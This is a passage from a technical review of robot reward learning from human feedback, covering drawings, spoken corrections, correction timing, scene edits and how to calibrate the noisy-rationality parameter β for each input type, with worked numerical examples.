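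Cabi and colleagues warn that reward sketching doesn't suit tasks where variable speed matters or the motion repeats, such as walking. Sketches can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a contractor sketched rewards for 500 and then 200 clips from a simulated world, taking about 90 seconds per clip. The curves followed the distance to the nearest apple, so the best strategy would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. To correct this, the researchers had to add a programmed bonus.

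### A likelihood for a drawn path

A confidence-aware learner could handle a drawn path by considering every trajectory that might have produced it. If d is the drawing, its likelihood is:

P(d | θ, β, σ) = Σ P(d | ξ, σ) · P(ξ | θ, β)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ. P(ξ | θ, β) is the probability of choosing ξ under the noisy-rational model. P(d | ξ, σ) is the probability of drawing the line d when trying to draw ξ, and σ is the typical pen error in pixels. Trajectories whose image lies far from the line contribute almost nothing.

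This is an illustration, as no published method appears to do it for drawings. In the closest work, *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, Suresh and Doshi (2021) have a robot learn to sort onions by watching a person through a noisy, partly blocked camera. They also sum over the trajectories that could have produced the observations, and keep the camera's errors separate from β. But they assume that the camera's error rates are known, and they set β by hand.

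Suppose the overhead camera shows three paths for the cup: low over the laptop, high over it, and around it. If the laptop matters to the person, the low path has a reward of 0 and the other two have a reward of 1. If only path length matters, the low path has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The learner starts by treating these two possibilities as equally likely, with β = 3, and the person draws a line straight across the laptop.

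| How the learner interprets the line | Probability that the laptop matters |
|---|---|
| The low path | 0.03 |
| The high path | 0.92 |
| Either one, using the sum | 0.35 |

A learner that converts the line into a single path becomes nearly certain of one answer or the other, depending on the height it chooses. The sum gives a weaker conclusion that still favours "only length matters", because a person who cared about the laptop would have gone around it about half the time.

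Pen error weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose the images of the straight path and the detour are 60 pixels apart at the laptop, and the drawn line passes between them, 20 pixels from the detour. Using only this point, a Gaussian pen error and a β of 3, the learner assigns "the laptop matters" a probability of 0.91 if σ is 10 pixels and 0.54 if σ is 40. Without a separate term for pen error, the learner would have to treat an unsteady line as a deliberate path or attribute it to a low β, though the person may know exactly what they want.

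Estimating β from such a drawing can seriously mislead the robot, because the drawing doesn't show height. Suppose the robot has no feature for the laptop, so its only hypothesis is that length matters, and it considers β = 0 and β = 3 equally likely. If the person physically demonstrates the high path they want, the probability that β = 0 rises to 0.88, a clear sign that the robot can't explain the input. If they draw that path perfectly on the overhead image, the probability falls to 0.41, because the line looks just like the short, low path that the robot expects. A second drawing from the side would show the height and let the robot detect the problem again, provided the person can make the two drawings match.

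## Words, the timing of corrections, and rearranging the scene

A push on a robot arm is often ambiguous, but it is rarely the only evidence of what the person wants. They may say something while pushing, they choose when to step in, and sometimes they could move the laptop instead of the arm. Researchers have built learners that use each of these signals to make a correction less ambiguous, but only one, QuickLAP, also estimates how far to trust an input.

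### Adding words to a push

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use a language model to interpret what somebody says during a correction. Their main example is a self-driving car whose driver can take the wheel. The driver steers away from some traffic cones and speaks at the same time. The system computes the change in feature totals, ΔΦ, as it would for a push on an arm. It sends this to the language model together with the driver's words, the current weights and a description of the features. For each feature i, the language model returns:

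- a mask rᵢ, which is 1 if the words concern this feature and 0 if they don't
- a shift μᵢ, the amount by which the feature's weight should change
- a confidence mᵢ in that shift, between 0 and 1

The mask determines which weights can change. Each new weight has a Gaussian prior centred on its old value, with variance vᵢ = α(rᵢ + ε), where ε is tiny. A masked-out weight therefore barely changes.

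The confidence determines how much the shift counts. Abi Nader and colleagues treat μᵢ as a noisy measurement of the difference between the person's weight and the robot's, with standard deviation

σᵢ = k(1 − mᵢ) / (mᵢ + ε′)

where k is a constant and ε′ is another tiny number. The most probable new weight is then

θ̂ᵢ′ = θ̂ᵢ + (σᵢ²ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (σᵢ²/vᵢ + 1)

When the confidence is near 0, σᵢ is very large and the step becomes vᵢΔΦᵢ, the basic update for physical corrections. When the confidence is near 1, the robot adds the whole shift and almost ignores the push. If k and vᵢ are both 1, the step is a weighted average of ΔΦᵢ and the shift μᵢ. The shift's weight is 16 percent at a confidence of 0.3, 50 percent at 0.5 and 84 percent at 0.7, so a moderate error in the confidence can change which signal dominates.

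Suppose the driver steers away from both a cone and a puddle, which raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4 and the puddle-distance feature by 0.3. "Stay away!" could refer to either. Abi Nader and colleagues expect the language model to mark both features as relevant, with small shifts and moderate confidence. "Stay away from cones" should produce a mask for cones only, with a large shift and high confidence. The table's assumed values are a shift of 1 for each feature at a confidence of 0.5 for the vague command, and a shift of 2 at 0.9 for the specific one.

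| What the driver says | Change in the cone weight | Change in the puddle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "Stay away!" | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| "Stay away from cones" | 1.98 | 0.00 |

In this example, the vague command strengthens both preferences without separating them. The specific command separates them, mainly because the mask blocks any change to the puddle weight.

To keep the updates stable, Abi Nader and colleagues also cap each shift at five times the size of ΔΦᵢ. As a side effect, words can't change the weight of a feature that the push left unchanged. If the driver steers around the cone at a constant speed and adds "and slow down", the robot learns nothing about speed.

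### How much the words helped

A simulated driver corrected the car up to four times in each of four road scenes. The driver's words ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the error in the learned weights after four corrections. The error depends only on the weights' relative sizes.

| Scene | Push only | Push and mask | QuickLAP | QuickLAP's reduction from push only |
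|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Several cones, puddles and cars | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

Abi Nader and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in error of over 70 percent, but error fell that much only in the two simplest scenes. The improvements were still large. Average error across the four scenes fell by 59 percent, and error fell by 56 percent in a separate simulation of a robot arm carrying an object around a block.

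Even vague words reduced the average error. It was 0.514 for the push alone, 0.277 when the push came with "Be careful", and 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone". The language model could interpret "Be careful" because it also received the feature changes the push caused. Without this information, the error was much higher.

The simulations provide little evidence that the formula for combining the two signals matters. A version that applied the language model's shift but left the push out of the update did about as well as the full method. In the most complex scene, its error was 0.202, compared with 0.206 for the full method. The simulated driver's phrases were easy to match to features, so the shift was usually good enough by itself.

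In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while explaining their corrections aloud. Both versions that used language had lower error than the push-only learner. In the main study, 15 non-experts watched the desired driving and then taught it to a simulated car using a steering wheel and pedals. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which were harder to interpret because they don't correspond to any one feature. The full method had lower error than both the push-only learner (p = 0.040) and the version without the push term (p = 0.015). Participants also preferred it to both, and rated it as more understanding and more collaborative than the push-only learner. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

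One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. Abi Nader and colleagues report that combining the speech with the steering prevented the wrong update that a learner using only the steering would typically make. They did not measure how well the method handles such contradictions in general. Recording and transcribing the speech and calling the language model twice took about three to six seconds per correction, a long delay in a moving car.

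### Whose confidence it is

QuickLAP gets its confidence values by prompting GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to rate its confidence in the shift it has proposed. The prompt tells it to be conservative. These values reflect the language model's confidence in its own interpretation, and don't directly measure how sure the driver is or how reliably the driver steers.

It also differs from β. The update has no separate confidence for the push, so a low mᵢ makes the robot rely more on the push even if the push was a slip. In the version with k and vᵢ equal to 1, the two shares always add up to 1 for a relevant feature, so the robot takes a full step even when it can't interpret either signal.

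The mask could provide some protection when a feature is missing. If someone says "keep the cup away from my face" and the robot has no feature for that distance, the language model could mask out every feature and stop almost all learning. This would be sensible, but the experiments didn't include such a case.

The formula also requires the confidence to be calibrated in a specific way. Abi Nader and colleagues set k to 1.2, so the difference between a shift and the person's true change should have a standard deviation of about 1.2 when the confidence is 0.5, and about 0.13 when it is 0.9. They assume the language model's numbers are reasonably calibrated and acknowledge that they haven't formally tested what happens when the numbers are wrong.

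Tests of language models on other tasks give some reason to doubt this assumption. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the models by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent gives a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access.

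Newer models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62 percent, but it settled only about 10 percent of them. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably widened the gap, because it favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

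Asking a model for its confidence may also be a poor way to measure it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. A designer with access to a model's internals might therefore do better by reading this signal. None of these experiments turned a spoken remark into changes in reward weights, so they don't establish how well calibrated QuickLAP's confidence values are.

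A learner can also use language without a confidence value. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines whole demonstrations with instructions, and its language model returns only a yes-or-no mask. If the instruction is "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person left out, such as "from the laptop". If several completions fit, the learner trains on all of them.

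Hwang and colleagues penalise the learner when its reward changes in response to a measurement that the mask marks as irrelevant. They don't delete the masked-out information, because a wrong mask would then remove something the learner needs. The designer sets the strength of the penalty once, which amounts to a fixed confidence in every mask. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the method did up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data.

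### What the timing of a correction reveals

People usually leave a robot alone while it seems to be doing the right thing, so the timing of their corrections is also evidence of what they want. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a block and someone grabs the arm just as it turns towards the red hole. The person is much more likely to do this if the block belongs in the blue hole than if it belongs in the red one.

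Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a neural network to estimate how likely a person is to step in at each moment of the robot's planned trajectory ξ, given a possible goal g. The network uses seven measurements, such as how directly the robot is moving towards the goal and how easily an observer could guess where it is heading. If every goal is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

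P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

where t is the moment of the intervention. A second model infers the goal from s, which records where the person grabs the arm and how they first move it. The robot combines the two:

P(g | t, s, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)^0.8 · P(s | g)^0.2

Suppose a person is ten times as likely to step in at this moment if the goal is the blue hole as if it is the red one, and the first movement fits both equally well. The exponents lower the probability that the goal is the blue hole from 0.91 to 0.86. Raising a likelihood to a power below 1 weakens it as evidence, so the exponents act as fixed confidence levels for the two signals.

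The method reduces ambiguity but doesn't estimate confidence. Like a learner with a fixed β, it can be misled by an input that none of its hypotheses explains. If someone grabs the arm to steady themselves, for example, the robot may wrongly infer that the block belongs in the blue hole.

In the study, 120 people supervised a seven-jointed robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed prepared paths, some of them wrong. For corrections in the first 90 percent of the path, the combined model inferred the goal from the start of a correction more accurately than a model using either signal alone. With later corrections included, the model without timing did better, because people often grabbed the arm when it was already close to the goal. Timing mainly helped the model infer the goal sooner. It added nothing once the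 person had let go, because people usually released the arm almost exactly where it should have been.

The network predicted interventions better with all seven measurements than with path efficiency alone, which noisy-rational models commonly use for this purpose. Efficiency helped, but it seems to explain only part of why people intervene when they do.

### Comparing the motion before and after a correction

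Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same 120 people to learn a value function, V, which scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. They turn every correction into pairs in which one moment should score higher than another:

- Before the intervention, each moment should score higher than the next, so V(xₜ) > V(xₜ₊₁). This assumes that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse until the person steps in.
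- After the intervention, the person's motion should score higher than the motion it replaced, at each of 30 matching points along the two paths.

Here xₜ describes the robot's motion at time t relative to a possible goal. The probability that a person prefers a to b is F((V(a) − V(b))/σ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise level σ works similarly to 1/β. Wang and Fitzgerald set it to 0.1 for every pair, so this method doesn't estimate confidence either.

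They tested the learned values by inferring the goal and forecasting how soon a person would step in. The table gives average results from the experiments they used to choose their settings. Lower is better for both measures.

| Pairs used | Error in the inferred goal | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| After the intervention | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |

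The corrected motion is more useful for inferring where the person wants the block, while the motion beforehand is more useful for predicting the next intervention. In the final comparison, a learner that used both kinds of pairs did well on both tasks, but on neither task did it do significantly better than a learner that used only the better kind for that task. The results were similar for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

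These tests gave the learner information that a deployed robot would not have. Wang and Fitzgerald used the true goals both to train the value functions and to make the forecasts. Every trajectory contained a correction, so the learner had to predict when a person would step in but not whether they would. No robot used the values to change its behaviour.

The learner that combined both kinds of pairs significantly outperformed a baseline based on *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) on both tasks. MILE learns a policy from interventions, so Wang and Fitzgerald had to adapt it to learn values instead. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the original method works.

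MILE is still useful for understanding what it means when a person does nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = F(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

The constant c stands for the effort of stepping in. If the person's own action is better by 1, the probability that they step in is 0.69 when c is 0.5 and 0.16 when c is 2. A person who does nothing may therefore be satisfied with the robot or find the controls too much trouble. In a study with ten people and a real arm, the model predicted interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on earlier corrections. The designer sets c by hand, which again fixes how much the timing counts.

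People's expectations also affect when they step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm that, without correction, would succeed in either 75 or 25 percent of its attempts. People missed 11.3 percent of the necessary corrections with the worse robot and 2.8 percent with the better one. They also interrupted 2.0 percent of the attempts in which the worse robot would have succeeded and 9.8 percent of those in which the better one would have. When the motion was direct or made the goal obvious, people corrected the better robot earlier than the worse one.

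A late correction can therefore reflect low expectations as well as mild dissatisfaction. This could be a problem for a robot that improves as it learns, because people may correct it sooner for the same mistake. MILE includes the person's expectations but assumes they are accurate.

The study also found that corrections involving more physical effort tended to be slightly more precise. The estimate of β from wasted effort instead assumes that a harder push in the same direction deserves less confidence. The finding doesn't directly contradict this assumption, because the study measured total effort rather than wasted effort, but it is a reason to check the assumption.

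### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A correction to the arm can remain ambiguous no matter how well the robot interprets its timing. Ngui and colleagues propose that the person change the scene instead. Their system, FERRET, replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, so the person's edit can only be about the objects they moved.

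Suppose the arm passes 5 cm from a laptop and 15 cm from a cup that stands 10 cm from the laptop. The person cares only about the laptop. The table shows what they might change by dragging the arm or moving the laptop.

| Measurement | Before | After dragging the arm | After moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm to laptop | 5 cm | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| Arm to cup | 15 cm | 35 cm | 15 cm |
| Laptop to cup | 10 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
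| Length of the arm's path | Unchanged | Longer | Unchanged |

A person who drags the arm may want to protect the laptop, the cup or both. If they move the laptop, the cup can't be their only concern. But this puts the laptop farther from both the arm and the cup, and the person might care about either distance.

FERRET learns a new feature from these edits, building on an existing method in which people teach a missing feature by moving the robot. Ngui and colleagues tested several neural networks for this. One, which they call the relational model, describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand and by properties such as its type. Moving the laptop to the left changes this description in the same way as moving the hand to the right, so the model can learn from both kinds of correction.

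In the test of the ambiguous case, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the examples came from moving the robot, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had initially stood, instead of learning that only the laptop mattered. When the examples came from moving the laptop away, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. Two versions of a more flexible model, which can also represent relations between objects, made the area to avoid too wide. The earlier method, which FERRET extends, couldn't connect the feature with the laptop.

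The more flexible models did better in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They learned almost perfectly that a closed cup gave the robot no reason to avoid the laptop. The best model therefore depends on the kind of preference, which the designer may not know in advance.

These results show that scene edits can contain information that arm movements lack, but they don't show that people will provide it. Ngui and colleagues generated all the examples themselves and have only planned a user study. In practice, a person might move the laptop to use it elsewhere, or push the cup aside by accident. FERRET has no confidence estimate that would let it discount such edits, so it would learn from them as if the person had meant to teach it.

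## How the input types differ, and how to set a confidence level for each

The table compares eight kinds of input that a reward learner can use.

| Input | What the person chooses from | What it leaves out | Typical errors | Effort | Has anyone modelled confidence and tested it with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by hand | Every path along which they can guide the arm | The reason for the path | Habits, awkward joint positions | High, for the whole task | Yes. Bobu and colleagues estimated β for 12 people, but no robot acted on it |
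| Teleoperation | Motions that the device allows | What they would do with better controls | Mode switches, delays, missing axes | High, and often slower than by hand | Yes. Zurek and colleagues used β to share control with 11 people |
| Physical correction | Pushes on the arm as it moves | Which of the changed features they meant | Sideways pushes, accidental changes | Low per push, but they must stay close | Yes. Bobu and colleagues used β to scale learning from 12 people |
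| Drawing | Lines on an image | Depth, timing, force | Unsteady lines, views that don't match | Low | No |
| Comparison | Two motions | Anything on which the two motions agree | Slips when the motions look alike | Low per answer, but many answers | Yes. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β for seven people |
| Stop command | Moments at which to stop the robot | What it should do instead | Stopping too early or too late | Very low, but they must watch | Only in simulation |
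| Language | Anything they could say | Exact amounts | Vague or ambiguous words | Low | Partly. Abi Nader and colleagues had a language model rate its own interpretation of what 15 people said |
| Scene edit | Places to which they can move objects | Preferences about speed or posture | Moving things for unrelated reasons | Moderate | No |

A single β for every input is hard to defend when the sources of error differ so much. The size of the choice set also affects what a given β means. Suppose β is 1 and the best option's reward is 1 higher than that of every other option. Under the noisy-rational formula, a person would pick the best option 73 percent of the time from two options, but only 0.3 percent of the time from a thousand. Designers can also define different choice sets for the same input. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch as a choice between pressing and not pressing, while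 Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the moments when the person could stop the robot. A β fitted with one definition shouldn't be reused with the other.

### Calibration on a known reward

One way to set β is to watch a person pursue a reward that the robot already knows. Ghosal and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They give the person a reward function r′, such as a score for each colour of tile in a grid.
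2. They ask for several inputs of one type that score well under r′.
3. They find the β that makes those inputs most probable.
4. They keep this value, β̂, and use it when the robot has to learn an unknown reward from the same type of input.

If the person makes the choices c₁, c₂ and so on, the third step is

β̂ = argmax Σᵢ [β · r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r′(c))]

where the inner sum runs over all the options c that were available for that choice. In their experiments, they used four known rewards with five inputs for each. With simulated people whose true β they knew, the average error in β̂ was between 0.048 and 0.06, depending on the type of input.

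For comparisons, suppose the robot shows someone ten pairs of motions. The better motion in each pair scores higher by 1, and the person picks it seven times. The best-fitting β predicts 70 percent correct answers. Setting e^β / (e^β + 1) to 0.7 gives β = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Suppose the robot learns a new reward from ten more answers like these. It considers only the true reward and its reverse, which scores the worse motion higher in every pair, and starts with even odds. Each right answer multiplies the odds for the true reward by e^β, and each wrong one divides them by e^β. Seven right answers and three wrong ones therefore give odds of e^(4β).

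| Assumed β | After seven right answers out of ten | After four right answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 to 1 for the true reward | 2 to 1 for its reverse |
| 0.85 | 30 to 1 for the true reward | 5 to 1 for its reverse |
| 5 | About 500 million to 1 for the true reward | 22,000 to 1 for its reverse |

Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will get four or fewer answers right in about one series out of twenty. A robot that assumes β = 5 would then be almost certain of the opposite of what the person wants, and would need a long run of correct answers to change its belief.

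Ten calibration answers give only a rough estimate of β. Six right answers would have given a β̂ of 0.41, and eight would have given 1.39. Ten right answers would have made β̂ infinite, and the robot would then treat the person's next answer as certainly correct, even if it was a mistake. A designer therefore needs more answers, a prior on β, or an upper limit on it.

A bigger problem is that people may not be able to adopt a reward on request. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can, and suggest that a practical system could fit β while averaging over unknown rewards, much as Bobu and colleagues did for whole demonstrations. Calibration also measures only the person's reliability. Because the robot is given the calibration reward, it can always represent what the person is trying to do, so β̂ can't reveal missing features. But if β later falls far below its calibrated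 value, that would be some evidence of a missing feature.

### Why a high guess does more harm than a low one

When β is high, a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues show that if a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by g, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg). When g = 1, this limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

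They also argue that a low guess for β does little harm when the person makes no mistakes. They go too far, though, in concluding from their proof that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate at any β, meaning that no other reward explains the choice better. Suppose the true reward puts motion A ahead of motion B by 0.2, while another candidate puts A ahead by 1. A person who makes no mistakes picks A. At β = 1, this choice has probability 0.55 under the true reward and 0.73 under the other candidate, so the other candidate explains it better.

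A correct choice still never counts against the true reward relative to random choice, because the best option always has at least average probability. In this example, the wrong candidate also ranks A above B, so a robot choosing between those two motions would still choose correctly.

Their simulations fit this weaker claim. When the assumed β was too low, the robot's regret was about the same as with the correct value, but its estimates of the weights were less accurate. When the assumed β was too high, regret rose as well.

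Guessing β too low can do damage when a robot combines several types of input, because the ratio between the β values determines which type has more influence when they disagree. Suppose two demonstrations favour hypothesis 1 and one comparison favours hypothesis 2, and treat each as a choice between two options with a reward gap of 1. If β is 1 for everything, the odds are e^(2 − 1), or 2.7 to 1, for hypothesis 1. If β should be 0.5 for the demonstrations and 2 for the comparison, the odds are 2.7 to 1 for hypothesis 2. Erring on the low side is therefore good advice for a single type of input, but it isn't enough when combining several.

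### Tests with simulated biases

People don't make purely random mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on simulated people with systematic biases. The task was to cross a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and the robot had to infer how much the person valued each colour. They compared a learner that fixed β at 1, one that fitted β, and an "oracle" that knew exactly how the simulated person chose.

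They simulated three biases by changing how the person valued or predicted the future:

- **Myopia:** the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- **Extremal bias:** the person attends to the most intense moment of a route and neglects the rest.
- **Optimism or pessimism:** the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones.

Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations with myopia or extremal bias, though the oracle often reduced it much further. In one test that combined both biases, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for the oracle. A regret of 0 is as good as knowing the true reward, and 1 is no better than acting at random.

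Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimistic person varied more from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on one reward was less useful for the next. When the optimism or pessimism was strong, no combination of reward function and β came close to reproducing the person's behaviour.

A good fit didn't guarantee success either. The formula described extremely myopic people well, but almost every reward function explained their behaviour equally well, so the robot couldn't identify the right one. Calibrating β can make a robot suitably cautious about such a person, but the robot may still not have enough information to learn what they want.

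A bias may also affect one type of input and not another. Someone who is too optimistic about where they will slide may plan a poor route, but that optimism doesn't affect how they compare two routes the robot has already completed. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a robot that recognised such a bias could ask for the unaffected type of input, but they didn't build one.

### Seven people and a slippery grid

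The same group tested calibration with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons across five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, they could look at two finished routes for as long as they liked, with a count of the steps on each colour.

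To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's inputs for the other four. They then compared the resulting regret with that of a learner that assumed β = 1.

| What the robot learned from | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever type it chose to request | Lower regret | 0.0001 |

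People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so β mattered less for that input type. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for, because it could then avoid requesting demonstrations from people who found them difficult.

The study supports calibration, but the evidence is limited. The results cover 35 trials by only seven people, and trials by the same person are not independent, so the p-values may be too small. Participants could also see their reward as a score on the screen while they played. It is still unclear whether a β measured this way also describes how people express their own preferences to a robot arm.

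### Which input to ask for

A robot can choose its next question by calculating each option's expected information gain, the average reduction in the entropy of its belief. This gain depends on β. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of four heights a person prefers for the cup, and the reward falls by 1 for each level the cup is away from that height. The robot can ask for a demonstration, in which the person picks any of the four heights, or for a comparison between the lowest and the highest. The robot could gain at most 2 bits.

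| β for both inputs | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 3 | 1.57 bits | 0.86 bits |

At low β, the person often demonstrates one of the middle heights, which gives the robot little information. The comparison removes those heights from the options. At high β, the demonstration is better because it can identify the exact height, while the comparison provides at most 1 bit.

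Ghosal and colleagues found this crossover in their grid world, which surprised them because a demonstration is a choice among so many more options. They also separated two effects of a wrong β, which can make the robot ask for the wrong type of input and misinterpret the answers. Asking for the wrong type did the main damage when comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations and the robot assumed β = 1 for both. When the robot overestimated β for every type and demonstrations were the most reliable, the main damage came from misinterpreting the answers.

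The person's difficulty in answering matters too. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the information gain from a question as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights. It is high when the options seem almost equally good to the person. An earlier method, volume removal, chose questions only by how unpredictable the answer was to the robot. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical motions is an optimal question by that standard, even though the robot would learn nothing from the answer. In their user studies, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer (p < 0.005).

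They also subtract a penalty for each question, to account for things like the person's time, and stop asking when the penalty exceeds the information expected from even the best question. This rule also depends on β. If the penalty for a question about the cup's height is 0.1 bits, the robot should ask nothing at β = 0.3. A robot that wrongly assumes β = 3 would expect 1.57 bits from a demonstration and keep asking.

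Bıyık and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations before comparisons, because the robot can then choose comparisons that settle what the demonstrations left unclear. Their proof that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse works for a single comparison. For a series, it assumes that choosing the best question at each step also produces the best series, which isn't always true. The proof also assumes that the robot will collect both kinds of input, so it doesn't contradict the finding that demonstrations from an unreliable person may be a poor use of their time.

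Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the reward and never makes mistakes, so each input rules out part of the space of possible weights. With five inputs of each type, demonstrations ruled out the most and stop commands the least, as the crossover would lead us to expect at very high β. With unlimited inputs, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting point. A stop command shows even less, because it compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself.

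Even unlimited, perfect input can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. If no path in a room goes near a laptop, nothing the person does there will reveal how much they care about laptops. Larian and colleagues therefore have the teacher choose a few informative layouts first, then inputs within them. In two simulated domains, this led to zero or nearly zero regret on layouts the learner hadn't seen, while randomly chosen inputs led to more regret.

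The ranking of input types also depended on how the teacher chose the inputs. In a grid with lava, the learner learned more from randomly chosen stop commands than from randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The method hasn't yet been extended to noisy human input, so these rankings aren't a substitute for measuring β.

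### Learning from several types at once

Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations to form a rough belief about the weights and then refine it with comparisons. They set β by hand, at 0.02 for demonstrations and effectively 1 for comparisons, so a unit of reward counts fifty times as much in a comparison. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons worked as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task.

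For a simulated robot arm, which is hard to control well, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. The poor demonstrations moved the belief away from the true weights, even with β as low as 0.02.

Fifteen people then taught a real arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five keyboard demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better when trained with both types of input, and they preferred that system (p < 0.05 for each). Many had struggled with the keyboard. After training with demonstrations alone, the robot often gave so much weight to avoiding the block that it didn't move toward the goal when the block was closer. But participants didn't find the combined system easier to use (p = 0.297), partly because the robot needed about 45 seconds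 to generate each question.

A learner can also combine input types without a list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains small neural networks to score the person's input above its alternatives. For a demonstration, the alternatives are random, smooth distortions of the same path. For a correction, they are the robot's original motion and distortions of the corrected one. For a ranking, they are the motions the person ranked lower. Training reduces the sum of the errors from all three input types.

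In this method, the designer gives an input type more influence by generating more comparisons from it, instead of setting a separate β for each type. Mehta and Losey gave all three types equal importance.

In simulation, a learner given six inputs had lower regret when they were split evenly across three types than when they were all of one type or split evenly between two (p < 0.05). Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. The learner that combined input types had lower regret than two earlier methods on all three tasks, and lower regret than a third on one task. The earlier methods used fewer types of input and learned in different ways, so the user study can't show how much of the improvement came from combining types.

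Because this learner doesn't use predefined features, it also avoids some of the misreadings that confidence estimates are meant to catch. It usually did better than learners that relied on a feature list when simulated people cared about something missing from that list. But it had to discover which features mattered, so it did no better, and sometimes worse, when the list was complete.

Metz and colleagues tested a wider range of combinations, using six types of simulated feedback in ten environments. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which score a group of similar situations) and preferences between two such groups. They trained a separate reward model for each type and added comparable amounts of noise to the feedback. The noise had the least effect on models trained on descriptions, while models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more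 of their agreement with the true reward.

Combining all six models had mixed results. In one simulated walking task, the average of their predictions worked as well as the best single type. In another, it did no better than the average single type. Metz and colleagues also tried giving each model less influence when it was uncertain, but this didn't solve the problem. A model can still be very certain about a reward it learned from consistently bad input. All the feedback came from software, so the experiment can't show which types people are good at giving.

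### Calibrating to one person's habits

β can tell a robot to learn less from an unreliable person, but it can't correct errors that follow a pattern. Suppose a driver always turns the wheel half as far as necessary. A learner that relies on β would discount the driver's steering, when it could simply double it.

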